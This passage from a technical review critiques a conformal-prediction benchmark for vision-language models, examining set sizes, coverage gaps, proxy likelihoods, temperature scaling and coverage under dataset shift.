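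### Do larger models know what they don't know?

The benchmark's best-known claim is that models which know more "also know better what they don't know". The evidence is that larger models in a family had smaller prediction sets. InternVL3's LAC sets shrank from 4.2 options at 1 billion parameters to 3.6 at 2 billion and 3.2 at 8 billion. But accuracy also rose, from 40% to 51% and then 57%, and higher accuracy can shrink sets by itself.

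Suppose a small model gives its four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.32, 0.05 and 0.03 on every question, and the options are right at exactly those rates, so the model is perfectly calibrated. With plenty of labelled questions and a 90% target, its LAC sets contain the top two options. A larger model always gives its answer a probability of 0.999 and is right 92% of the time. Its sets contain only one option, but its ECE is about 0.08, compared with 0 for the small model. The larger model's sets are smaller because it is more accurate, but its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is 0.5 for both models because neither one's confidence ever changes.

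Something similar may have happened with Gemma 3. Between the 12B and 27B versions, accuracy rose from 50% to 54% and LAC sets shortened from 4.0 options to 3.7. The entropy bound puts average overconfidence between 0.35 and 0.50 for the 12B version and between 0.41 and 0.46 for the 27B version. Calibration may therefore have stayed the same or even worsened while the sets got shorter.

The benchmark reports neither AUROC nor a comparison of set sizes among models of equal accuracy, so it doesn't show whether larger models' confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones. According to Zeng and colleagues, set size depends on whether the score ranks true candidates ahead of wrong ones, and a model can improve this ranking just by answering more questions correctly. Larger models also don't always have smaller sets. InternVL3-2B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B both averaged 3.6 options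 per LAC set, although the second has 36 times as many parameters. Some of the model sizes in the paper are also unreliable. It lists Llama 4 Scout at 7 billion parameters, while Meta gives 109 billion in total and 17 billion active at a time.

*Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* tested models on images unlike those they were meant to classify and on images with no clear answer. Newer and larger models did better, but they still tended to make things up because they followed instructions too strictly. Azad and colleagues may have encouraged the same habit by telling models to choose an option "even if uncertain". Their study can't show whether a larger model would have declined to answer when it should have.

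### Coverage above and below the target

On the easy datasets, the coverage of the APS sets was well above the 90% target, reaching 99.9% for InternVL3-2B on ScienceQA and 99.6% for InternVL3-8B on AI2D. Azad and colleagues used APS without randomisation, but that can't fully explain the excess. Non-randomised APS is still a valid score function, so its coverage should stay close to the target unless scores tie.

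The missing randomisation could cause the excess coverage if the software also puts the model's top answer into every empty set. Suppose a model gives many of its right answers a probability above 0.999. Their APS scores are then also above 0.999, among the highest, so the 90% cut-off may fall among them, say at 0.9995. If the model gives its top answer to a new question a probability of 0.9997, that answer's score exceeds the cut-off and the set is empty. Applied exactly as defined, the method would mostly miss the questions the model is surest about. Adding the top answer to each empty set would turn nearly all these misses into hits, and coverage would rise towards 100%. Rounding could have a similar effect. If software stores 0.9999 as 1, many right answers tie at the cut-off, and the sets keep all of them.

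This explanation is inferred from the published figures, but it fits them well. Confident correct answers are common on ScienceQA and AI2D, where APS coverage averaged 97%, and rare on MathVision, where it averaged 89%. LAC gives confident correct answers its lowest scores, so they are never near the cut-off, and LAC's coverage stayed close to 90% on all six datasets.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025) also found this excess in *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management*. They applied the same form of APS to three LLaVA models and reported average coverage of 97% to 98%, compared with about 90% for LAC. Kostumov and colleagues had tested two of the same models, and averaging the LAC and APS coverage for those two reproduces the earlier figures almost to the last digit on all five datasets. The two papers evidently share results, so they count as one piece of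 evidence.

The match also shows that Kostumov and colleagues averaged LAC and APS, as Ye and colleagues had. This average may exaggerate the uncertainty of accurate, confident models, because APS overshoots most on them. In Azad and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was more than 12 points more accurate than the 3B version and had shorter LAC sets (3.6 against 4.0 options), but its APS sets were longer (4.6 against 4.4). Including APS in the average may therefore partly explain Kostumov and colleagues' finding that the most accurate models can have the longest sets.

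LAC and APS set sizes aren't directly comparable on easy data because the two scores differ in coverage. On ScienceQA, APS sets averaged 3.0 options and LAC sets 1.7, but APS sets also included the right answer six percentage points more often. On MathVision and MMMU-Pro, where both scores came close to the target coverage, the sets were about the same size.

Molmo 7B has the opposite problem. Its APS sets for MathVision contained the right answer only 83.7% of the time. If Azad and colleagues divided the 1,530 MathVision questions evenly, 765 of them set the cut-off and 765 tested it, and random variation in both halves gives the observed coverage a standard deviation of

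$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{765} + \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{765}} \approx 0.015$$

The shortfall of 6.3 points is about four standard deviations, and chance alone would rarely produce one this large among the paper's 288 coverage figures for the 16 models. The same model's LAC sets covered 85.5%. Azad and colleagues describe the shortfalls as minor, but a gap of this size suggests that the probabilities were read incorrectly or that the calibration and test questions were not exchangeable. For instance, splitting a dataset in its original order could put harder questions in the test half.

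#### The margin score

The benchmark includes a third score function, which Azad and colleagues call the margin score. As printed, it is

$$s_{\text{margin}}(x, y) = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest probabilities for question $x$. The option $y$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so all the options of a question have the same score, and the set must contain either all of them or none. A high score is supposed to mean a poor fit, so the empty sets would go to the questions with the widest margins, on which the model is most confident.

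The reported results can't come from this formula. InternVL3-8B's margin sets for ScienceQA averaged 1.0 options with 92% coverage, but the formula would have to give full lists to 92% of the questions to reach that coverage, which would make the average set much larger. The researchers probably used a different score that does depend on the option, such as the gap between an option's probability and that of its strongest rival. The margin results are hard to use until someone confirms which score it was.

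Based on the benchmark, Azad and colleagues recommend LAC for factual questions, APS for difficult reasoning, and the margin score for medical questions, where two diagnoses often compete. But on WorldMedQA-V, the margin sets were larger than the LAC sets for 15 of the 16 models, averaging 4.5 options against 4.0, with slightly lower coverage. On the two hardest reasoning datasets, APS did no better than LAC in either size or coverage. APS might still cover the hardest questions within a dataset better, but average coverage doesn't measure this. On these figures, LAC is the better default for all six datasets.

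### When a model hides its probabilities

Gemini and Claude returned no token probabilities, so Azad and colleagues asked them to write a likelihood for each option in a fixed format and used those numbers in place of softmax probabilities.

To test this proxy, they compared GPT-4o mini's written likelihoods with its true token probabilities on 36 to 120 questions from each of five datasets. A correlation of 1 would mean that one rises in a straight line with the other.

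| Dataset | Questions | Average true probability | Average written likelihood | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 120 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| AI2D | 112 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| MMMU | 36 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| MathVision | 65 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| MMMU-Pro | 119 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.04 |

Azad and colleagues call the alignment between the written numbers and the true probabilities moderate to strong. The average Pearson correlation is 0.29, so a straight-line fit would typically explain less than a tenth of the variation in the true probabilities. On MMMU-Pro the two are practically unrelated. The highest value, on MMMU, comes from only 36 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.69. The average rank correlation is somewhat higher, at 0.41. The table has no row for the medical dataset, where a check would be most useful.

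The conformal guarantee covers any fixed score function, so a proxy that matches the true softmax probabilities poorly makes the prediction sets larger but doesn't invalidate them. Azad and colleagues write, to the contrary, that proxy methods lack the formal guarantees of conformal prediction with true probabilities. The true softmax probability also isn't necessarily the right standard for a proxy. Xuan and colleagues found stated confidence to be better calibrated in models that reason with images, and such models might write more useful likelihoods than GPT-4o mini did. A proxy should be judged by the size of its sets at the same coverage.

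The published results don't allow that judgement. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each have the same accuracy, coverage and set sizes listed for all six datasets. GPT-4o mini's accuracy is listed as 62% throughout, although the main results give it 24% on MathVision and 72% on ScienceQA. Someone seems to have copied one set of numbers across the row. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash has separate results for each dataset, with LAC sets ranging from 2.8 options on AI2D to 9.1 on MMMU-Pro. Its figures are all multiples of 1/60, rounded, which suggests about 60 test questions per dataset. If another 60 were used for calibration, observed coverage would have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so the figures are too noisy to rank Gemini against other models.

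#### Sets from repeated answers

Scores can also be computed from sampled answers, using an option's share of the samples as its probability, but this works badly when a model keeps giving the same answer. Suppose a model is right on 80% of four-option questions and always repeats its answer to a given question. The right answer then has a frequency of 1 on 80% of the calibration questions and 0 on the rest. To reach 90% coverage, the cut-off has to admit options that never appeared in the samples, so every set contains all four options. Seifi and colleagues found something close to this on ScienceQA, where ten samples usually agreed.

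Open-ended questions have no complete list of options to fall back on, so a prediction set can contain only answers that the model produces. Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction*, measured how much this limits coverage by sampling 24 short answers per question from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They used questions from TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, and OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge. The 24 answers included an acceptable one for about 88% of the TextVQA questions and 85% of the OK-VQA questions. A 90% coverage target was therefore out of reach, and they aimed for 80% on TextVQA and 75% on OK-VQA. They counted an OK-VQA answer as correct if at least one of ten human annotators had given it, so a stricter rule would have lowered the 85% figure.

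Because samples cost money, Zheng and Zhu's method, CASA, draws more of them for hard questions. On TextVQA, the questions that were hardest for the model received about 1.5 times as many samples as those it always got right. At the smallest of three sampling budgets, CASA needed 44% fewer samples than a scheme with a fixed number per question to produce sets of the same size. The fixed scheme also missed its coverage target in three of ten random splits of the data, while CASA reached it in all ten. CASA doesn't help when the model gives the same wrong answer to a question every time.

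#### A second model as judge

In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to estimate the probability that another model's answer is correct, instead of questioning the original model further. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on the answers that seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, gave to questions from 20 benchmarks, 11 of them with images. The estimator takes the question, image and answer as input. It needs one pass and no access to the original model's probabilities.

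On 1,953 held-out responses, the estimator ranked answers far better than stated confidence did.

| Method | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.326 | 0.299 |
| Stated confidence after Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.232 | 0.034 |
| *Pinocchio* | 0.863 | 0.164 | 0.107 |

Stated confidence has the lower ECE after Platt scaling, but better ranking shortens prediction sets. Some of the estimator's advantage comes from labels identifying the benchmark and the model that produced the answer. Without them, its AUROC was 0.813. The estimator can use these labels to learn how often each model fails on each benchmark, but a hospital's own questions wouldn't have a benchmark label it had seen. The estimator also ranked right answers above wrong ones on questions where the original models disagreed, so it does more than recognise hard questions.

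Its ranking transfers better than its calibration. On four open models not used in its training, AUROC was still about 0.8, but ECE was between 0.21 and 0.30. Recalibrating on 100 labelled answers reduced ECE to between 0.05 and 0.08.

Hayes and colleagues also tested sampling methods, including a conformal method that needs no probabilities, on the text-only model Llama 3.1 8B. The methods worked as expected on easy questions with short answers, but on hard reasoning questions they all ranked answers little better than chance, and drawing more samples didn't help.

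A user could get prediction sets from the estimator by presenting each option as if it were the model's answer and using 1 minus the estimated probability as the conformal score. The size of these sets is hard to predict because the estimator was trained on answers that models chose, often with their reasoning attached, and no model chose or argued for most of the options on a list.

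## Whether better-calibrated probabilities give better prediction sets

In tests on image classifiers, calibrating the probabilities with temperature scaling mostly doesn't make prediction sets smaller. It makes APS sets larger and leaves the size of LAC sets almost unchanged, although it does make APS coverage more even across classes.

Conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores. If a user squared every LAC score, the cut-off would be squared too, and every set would stay the same. Even a recalibration that greatly improves the probabilities therefore leaves the sets unchanged, unless it changes how options from different questions rank against each other. Temperature scaling can change that ranking when there are three or more options, because the softmax divides by a different sum for each question. With two options, the top probability depends only on the gap between the two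 logits, so every temperature gives the same LAC sets, and the same APS sets if the user leaves out the randomisation.

### Set sizes before and after calibration

In *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied six calibration methods to ResNet50, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. All six reduced ECE, from 0.088 to between 0.030 and 0.044, but enlarged the APS sets at a 90% target. The average set grew from 4.9 classes to 6.7 with temperature scaling and to 12.5 with mixup, which trains the model on blended images. Mixup and one other method produce a different model, so their effect on the sets may not come from calibration alone. RAPS sets also grew. LAC sets showed no clear trend. Across three CIFAR-100 classifiers, temperature scaling changed their average size by about 0.1 or less,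 increasing it in one and decreasing it in two.

Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, found the same pattern and also measured coverage for each class. For every classifier, they averaged the coverage gaps of the 5% of classes furthest from the 90% target. The table shows this average before and after temperature scaling for five of their six classifiers. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes.

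| Classifier | Fitted temperature | LAC set size | APS set size | LAC class gap (points) | APS class gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.3 → 11.1 | 23.1 → 23.9 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 1.02 | 2.73 → 2.76 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 24.9 → 25.2 | 15.7 → 14.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.3 → 9.1 | 13.9 → 12.9 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
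| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.3 → 6.5 | 11.5 → 12.2 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.0 → 1.1 | 11.1 → 11.2 | 5.0 → 2.4 |

Overall coverage stayed within 0.1 points of the target throughout, as expected from the conformal guarantee. The APS class gap shrank in every row, which matters if the classes are diseases and the sets keep missing one of them. But the sets also got larger. On ImageNet, ResNet152's gap fell by 2.2 points while its average set grew by nearly five classes. LAC has the smallest sets and the most uneven coverage, and temperature scaling has little effect on either.

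The increase in average set size comes from many photographs, not a few extreme ones. For ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, about a third of the APS sets got larger, about half stayed the same size, and the rest got slightly smaller.

In earlier work, Angelopoulos and colleagues temperature-scaled their ImageNet classifiers before building any sets, and their APS sets for ResNet152 averaged 10.4 classes. That is close to Dabah and Tirer's figure after temperature scaling and far above their 6.3 without it. Temperature scaling therefore probably caused some of the length that RAPS was designed to remove.

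### Why APS sets grow

A higher temperature moves probability to the unlikely options, so the running total in APS climbs more slowly. Both papers prove that raising the temperature lowers the APS scores. The cut-off falls as well, so the sets grow only if the totals on ordinary questions fall further than the cut-off does.

Suppose a model chooses among 100 classes. The cut-off is 0.95, the APS score from a hard calibration question on which five classes have about 0.19 each and the right answer ranks fifth. On an ordinary new question, the model gives 0.90 to its top answer and 0.06 to the second, and spreads the last 0.04 almost evenly over the other 98 classes. The top two total 0.96, which exceeds the cut-off, so the set contains only the top answer.

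Raising the temperature to 1.5, about what Dabah and Tirer fitted for CIFAR-100, lowers the hard question's score from 0.95 to 0.73. On the ordinary question, the top two probabilities become 0.57 and 0.09, and the 98 unlikely classes have 0.33 between them, about 0.0034 each. Because the top two total 0.67, 17 of the unlikely classes fit in before the total passes 0.73, and the set grows from one class to 19.

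The same change does much less harm when each question has four options. Suppose the hard question has probabilities of 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05, with the third option correct, and the ordinary question has probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01.

| | APS cut-off | APS set, ordinary question | LAC threshold on probability | LAC set, ordinary question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes | 0.95 → 0.73 | 1 → 19 | 0.19 → 0.15 | 1 → 1 |
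| Four options | 0.95 → 0.91 | 1 → 2 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 1 → 1 |

Under LAC, the 98 unlikely classes each stay far below the threshold, however much they have between them.

The example assumes that the same calibration question sets the cut-off at both temperatures, as Dabah and Tirer do in their analysis. The measurements are stronger evidence than their proof or the one by Xi and colleagues. Dabah and Tirer prove only that small changes towards a more confident prediction have the expected effect at high enough temperatures. Xi and colleagues prove that an upper limit on the average set size falls as the temperature falls, but not that the size itself falls.

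### Fitting the temperature to set size

If calibration lengthens APS sets, a user who cares only about their length should fit the temperature differently. Xi and colleagues proposed conformal temperature scaling, or ConfTS, which replaces the log-likelihood with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ConfTS}}(T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat{q}(T) - s_{\text{APS}}(x_i, y_i; T)\big)^2$$

Here $\hat{q}(T)$ is the conformal cut-off at temperature $T$, and $s_{\text{APS}}$ is the score of the right answer without randomisation. The smallest set that contains the right answer has that answer as its last option. If the right answer's score is far below the cut-off, the set probably includes unnecessary options, and if it is above, the set misses the answer. The loss penalises both cases. One part of the labelled data is used to compute $\hat{q}(T)$ and another to compute the scores. The final cut-off must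 be computed on a third part for the guarantee to hold.

Across six ImageNet classifiers with a 90% coverage target, ConfTS reduced the average size of APS sets from 11.0 classes without scaling to 5.0, and of RAPS sets from 7.0 to 3.6, while keeping coverage at the target. The temperatures fitted for this target ranged from 0.52 to 0.79, whereas calibrating an overconfident classifier requires a temperature above 1.

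However, the loss approaches 0 as $T$ approaches 0, whatever the sets look like, because the top option takes all the probability and every APS score approaches 1. The moderate temperatures must therefore be local minima or the points where the fitting procedure happened to stop. Xi and colleagues also found that at temperatures between 0.12 and 0.20, the computer rounds the smallest probabilities to zero, so many options tie and the sets get longer again.

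Shorter sets may also cover some classes less well. Dabah and Tirer tried temperatures from 0.3 to 2 and found that lower ones gave shorter APS sets but larger gaps in class coverage. They recommend fitting one temperature for calibration, to produce the probability the user sees, and choosing another to balance set size against class coverage. The user can estimate that balance from the labels already used for calibration, without using the labels reserved for the cut-off. A radiology department could then report a calibrated probability of 0.74 alongside a set built at another temperature, and both would rank the diagnoses in the same order.

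### From image classes to visual questions

The closest evidence on vision-language models comes from Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2024), in *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* They tested 17 large pre-trained models. Eight were trained on images and text together, including LLaVA and several versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. For the main tests, they kept each model fixed and trained a single layer on top of it to classify photographs, so none of the models answered questions in words.

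Fillioux and colleagues applied temperature scaling to eight of the models on ImageNet, only two of which, CLIP and MetaCLIP, had learned from text. They used a temperature of 1.1 for all eight rather than fitting each model separately, and ECE fell in every case. APS sets grew by between 17% and 43%, and CLIP's went from 9.5 classes to 11.1. LAC sets changed by at most 0.02 classes. Under APS, coverage of the worst-covered class rose for seven of the eight models, but by less than three percentage points. For CLIP it rose from 55.6% to 56.4%, still far below the 90% target.

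One comparison shows how strongly APS depends on the unlikely classes. A model similar in design to CLIP, but trained only on labelled ImageNet photographs, was more accurate than CLIP (76% against 72%) and had smaller LAC sets (2.4 classes against 3.0). But its APS sets averaged 39 classes, four times as many as CLIP's.

Fillioux and colleagues also adapted CLIP to new tasks with 16 labelled images per class. Across eleven datasets, the average APS set shrank from 7.0 classes to between 2.9 and 3.5. They link this improvement to earlier evidence that adapted models are more overconfident. But LAC sets also shrank, from 5.3 classes to about 2.1, even though temperature barely affects them, so better accuracy after adaptation is the likelier explanation.

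Nearly all these results come from tasks with 100 or 1,000 classes, while most visual questions have four to ten options. Xi and colleagues ran one test in that range, classifying AG News stories into four topics. ConfTS shortened APS sets by only 0.1 to 0.2 topics, from an average of about two. That fits the four-option example, since a set has few unlikely options to include when there are few options in total.

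CIFAR-10 has ten classes and showed almost no change either, but its classifiers were about 95% accurate, so a single answer was usually enough to meet the coverage target. Vision-language models are far less accurate on the ten-option questions of MMMU-Pro. Their raw confidence can also be much further off than that of these image classifiers, and correcting it might require a much higher temperature. It is therefore uncertain how much calibration would enlarge APS sets on hard visual questions. LAC users can calibrate the probabilities for display without expecting the sets to change much.

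### Adding up softmax probabilities without a conformal cut-off

Supporters of recalibration could reply that good probabilities make the conformal step unnecessary, since the user could add options to the set until their calibrated probabilities total 90%. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this rule on nine ImageNet classifiers after temperature scaling. Each of their 100 trials used 20,000 photographs for calibration and another 20,000 for testing. Results for three of the nine classifiers are shown here.

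| Classifier | Coverage, softmax total | Size, softmax total | Size, APS | Size, RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 89.5% | 9.8 | 10.4 | 2.1 |
| ResNeXt101 | 88.9% | 17.1 | 19.7 | 2.0 |
| Inception | 88.5% | 75.4 | 89.1 | 5.3 |

On these data, the main fault of the softmax sets is their length. Their coverage fell short of the target by only 0.4 to 1.5 points across all nine. Correcting this shortfall with APS made the sets slightly longer, while RAPS, which penalises options far down the list, made them much shorter.

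Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, made the comparison with five options, close to the number in a visual question. For example, a robot might be told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. A text-only language model, PaLM-2L, is given a description of the scene and proposes four next steps, and the researchers add a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model's softmax probabilities for the five options determine the prediction set. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out; otherwise it asks a person to choose. Their system, KnowNo, builds the sets with LAC, while the baseline, Simple Set, adds options until their total softmax probability reaches the chosen level.

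In tests on real robots, Ren and colleagues adjusted the level for Simple Set until both methods produced successful plans equally often.

| Task | Method | Level requested | Plans that succeeded | Average set size | Decisions needing help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 1.72 | 58% |
| Sorting toy food | Simple Set | 58% | 76% | 2.04 | 72% |
| Kitchen tasks | KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 2.22 | 67% |
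| Kitchen tasks | Simple Set | 76% | 87% | 2.38 | 81% |

Here the softmax sets erred in the opposite direction from those on ImageNet. Simple Set reached 76% when its target was 58%. With a target of 75% in the sorting task, it triggered a request for help at 87% of the steps.

When there are few options, the last one added to a set often raises the total probability well above the target. If the top two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.32, a target of 75% gives a set with a total of 92%. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoided this by randomly dropping the last option some of the time. The robot tasks also allowed more than one acceptable step, and a set counted as a success if it contained any of them. Both effects raise the success rate above the target, even if the probabilities are accurate.

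KnowNo also reached its target with a worse model. Ren and colleagues replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E regardless of what they stood for, and the plans still succeeded 87% of the time against a target of 85%. The conformal cut-off compensated for the bias only by making the system ask for more help. The sets averaged 2.5 options, and the system would have needed help on 86% of tasks.

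#### A bound for an overconfident vision-language model

Overconfidence makes softmax sets too short, and in some vision-language models it is large enough to outweigh the overshoot from the last option. The published figures for Gemma 3 27B in Azad and colleagues' benchmark are enough to show this. Its average entropy was 0.071 and its accuracy 54%. A question whose top probability is below 0.90 has an entropy of at least

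$$-0.9\log 0.9 - 0.1\log 0.1 \approx 0.325$$

so at most 0.071/0.325, or 22%, of the questions can be of this kind. On all the others, the top answer alone reaches 90% and the set stops there. Even if every longer set contained the right answer and none of them was needed for a question the model already had right, coverage couldn't exceed 54% + 22% = 76%. The same calculation for MMMU-Pro gives a limit of 64%.

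These limits apply to the raw probabilities, and temperature scaling would reduce the shortfall. LAC stayed close to 90% without it.

#### If the probabilities were perfectly calibrated

Suppose a model's probabilities are exactly right for every combination it gives, so that when it gives four options 0.60, 0.32, 0.05 and 0.03, they are correct 60%, 32%, 5% and 3% of the time. Then a set whose softmax probabilities add up to at least 90% contains the right answer at least 90% of the time, even among questions with the same probabilities. This is stronger than the conformal guarantee, which holds only on average over all questions. LAC could still give smaller sets. In the earlier example, where half the questions are clear and half are murky, LAC's sets average 1.5 options and the softmax rule's average 2.0.

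ECE doesn't measure this kind of calibration, because it covers only the top answer. Suppose a model gives its options probabilities of 0.70, 0.22, 0.05 and 0.03 on every question, and they are right 70%, 12%, 11% and 7% of the time. Its confidence in the top answer matches its accuracy, so its ECE is 0. But the first two options have a total softmax probability of 92% and include the right answer only 82% of the time. Changing the temperature can't correct the lower probabilities without making the 0.70 wrong. With plenty of labelled questions, LAC would keep three options, which include the right answer 93% of the time.

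Even the top answer's confidence may be less reliable than a low ECE suggests. Kumar and colleagues found that LLaMA-13B's ECE on text questions ranged from 0.01 to 0.07 across subjects, but that most subjects had a large gap between confidence and accuracy in at least one confidence bin. To know whether softmax sets reach 90% coverage, a user therefore has to test the sets on labelled questions, and the same labels would be enough to set a conformal cut-off.

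## Whether the coverage guarantee holds for the questions that matter

The conformal guarantee applies only to the average over all questions. Prediction sets that contain the right answer 90% of the time overall can still omit it much more often on X-rays of children, on a rare disease, or on questions where the set has only one option. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which fails if new images come from a different scanner or new questions use different wording.

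### The accuracy of one-option sets

Suppose a model answers 100 diagnostic questions with four options each. For 60 of them, the prediction set has one option, and that option is right 50 times. For the other 40, the set contains all four options, so it always includes the right one. Coverage is (50 + 40)/100 = 90%, as guaranteed, but the one-option answers are right only 83% of the time, and a doctor is most likely to accept those answers without checking. The four-option sets raise coverage but don't help the doctor choose a diagnosis.

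In general, if coverage is exactly $1-\alpha$ and a share $f$ of the questions get one-option sets, every miss could fall among those sets. The guarantee therefore rules out only an accuracy below

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{f}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $f = 0.6$ the floor is 83%, so the example is the worst case. The floor drops as one-option sets become rarer, to 50% at $f = 0.2$ and to zero at $f = 0.1$. Real one-option sets can be well above the floor, as Kumar and colleagues' were on exam questions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, so a user has to check it on labelled questions.

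### Why coverage can't hold for every question

Ideally, the 90% coverage guarantee would apply to each question separately, but conformal prediction can't ensure this. In *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*, Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026) call this limitation well known.

If a kind of image makes up only one question in a million, a sample of 1,000 labelled questions has a 99.9% chance of containing none. If only the right answer for these images changed, from B to C, a user would almost always have the same labelled questions and would therefore build the same prediction sets. To guarantee 90% coverage for these images, the sets must include C at least 90% of the time when C is right. They must therefore also include C at least 89.9% of the time when B is right and C is wrong.

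A method that makes no assumptions can't guarantee 90% coverage on each question and also return useful sets. To guarantee it for a rare image, the method would have to include each answer option about 90% of the time. The set for a four-option question would then contain about 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 options on average, as many as if the model scored options at random. Almost any image is rare enough for this to apply if it is described in enough detail.

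A more modest aim is 90% coverage within each of a few groups. Suppose that 90% of a hospital's X-rays show adults and 10% show children, and that a single cut-off gives 92% coverage for adults and 72% for children. Average coverage is 90%, so the guarantee holds. The hospital can instead compute a separate cut-off for children from labelled X-rays of children. New X-rays of children are exchangeable with those, so coverage for children is then at least 90%. The hospital has to choose the groups in advance and label enough images in each.

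Guaranteeing coverage for each class, meaning each correct answer, takes one more step because the class of a new image is unknown. The user compares each option's score with a cut-off computed from labelled images for which that option was correct. This works for a fixed list of diagnoses but makes little sense for the letters of a multiple-choice question, since B stands for something different each time.

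Coverage for each set size is easier to measure than to guarantee. In the first example, it is 83% for one-option sets and 100% for four-option sets. A new cut-off for the one-option sets would change which questions get one option. A user could instead group questions by the model's top softmax probability, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, and calibrate each group separately.

Coverage can differ greatly between classes. Fillioux and colleagues measured the coverage of the worst-covered ImageNet class for each of their models, using an overall coverage target of 90%.

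| Model | LAC set size | Worst class, LAC | Worst class, APS | Worst class, RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-B) | 3.0 | 43% | 56% | 42% |
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 1.3 | 36% | 53% | 46% |
| LLaVA | 1.3 | 42% | 54% | 51% |
| DINOv2-G (images only) | 1.2 | 24% | 46% | 35% |

DINOv2-G is the most accurate of the four models and has the smallest LAC sets, yet its worst class has the lowest coverage. An accurate model can reach 90% coverage overall with little more than one option per photograph, so its misses can be concentrated in a few hard classes. Part of the shortfall is chance, because the lowest of 1,000 measured figures would fall below 90% even if every class had a true coverage of 90%. With 25 test photographs per class, the lowest would be about 68%, so chance alone can't explain a figure of 24%.

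### When the questions change

If one in ten new X-rays comes from a scanner that produced none of the labelled images, the sets could in the worst case miss the correct answer for every X-ray from that scanner. With 90% coverage on the rest, overall coverage would fall to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, and the user could not tell this from the sets.

A change in the mix of patients can also lower coverage. If half of the patients at a second hospital are children, the single cut-off gives coverage of 0.5 × 92% (adults) + 0.5 × 72% (children) = 82%. Separate cut-offs for adults and children would keep it at 90%, provided that the images within each group were like those at the first hospital. Calibrating by group therefore protects against changes in the mix but not against a new scanner, which can change the images within each group.

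To test what happens when the questions change, Azad and colleagues set an APS cut-off for 90% coverage on one dataset and measured coverage on another. In the table below, each row is the dataset they used to set the cut-off, and each column is the dataset they applied it to.

| Calibrated on | AI2D | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | MathVision | ScienceQA | WorldMedQA-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D | 98% | 95% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 95% |
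| MMMU | 96% | 90% | 97% | 95% | 96% | 90% |
| MMMU-Pro | 90% | 83% | 94% | 89% | 90% | 83% |
| MathVision | 93% | 89% | 96% | 93% | 94% | 89% |
| ScienceQA | 98% | 91% | 100% | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| WorldMedQA-V | 90% | 87% | 93% | 90% | 90% | 87% |

The conclusion that "coverage remains stable under shift" is based on average coverage of 93.5% within a dataset and 92.8% across datasets. But six of the thirty transfers fell below the 90% target. A cut-off from MMMU-Pro gave 83% coverage on MMMU and WorldMedQA-V, so the sets missed the right answer 17% of the time when the user had asked for 10%. If each dataset was split in half, chance would typically move the MMMU figure by about two points, so it is unlikely to explain a seven-point shortfall. The average stayed high because other transfers had coverage near 100%, but extra coverage on diagrams doesn't help a patient whose diagnosis is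 missing from the set.

The largest shortfalls came from calibrating on the hardest dataset, so calibrating on harder questions is not always the cautious choice. The number of options may be one reason. In this study, MMMU-Pro has up to ten options per question and MMMU has up to five. Suppose a model does no better than chance and gives ten options nearly equal probabilities. The APS cut-off for 90% coverage is then 0.9, and the sets keep nine of the ten options. On a question with five equally likely options, four options have a total probability of 0.8 and all five have a total of 1.0, so the same cut-off keeps four and coverage is 80%.

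Cut-offs from the easy datasets caused no coverage shortfalls, but they probably produced large prediction sets. The model gets many questions in those datasets right with high confidence, which pushes the APS cut-off close to 1. A cut-off that high keeps nearly every option when the model is less sure. Azad and colleagues do not report set sizes for these transfers.

LAC could have the opposite problem and include the right answer too rarely. If the right answer has a probability of at least 0.60 on 90% of easy questions, LAC keeps only options at 0.60 or above. On a harder dataset where the right answer reaches 0.60 only half the time, coverage would be 50%. The test included only APS, so it doesn't measure this effect.

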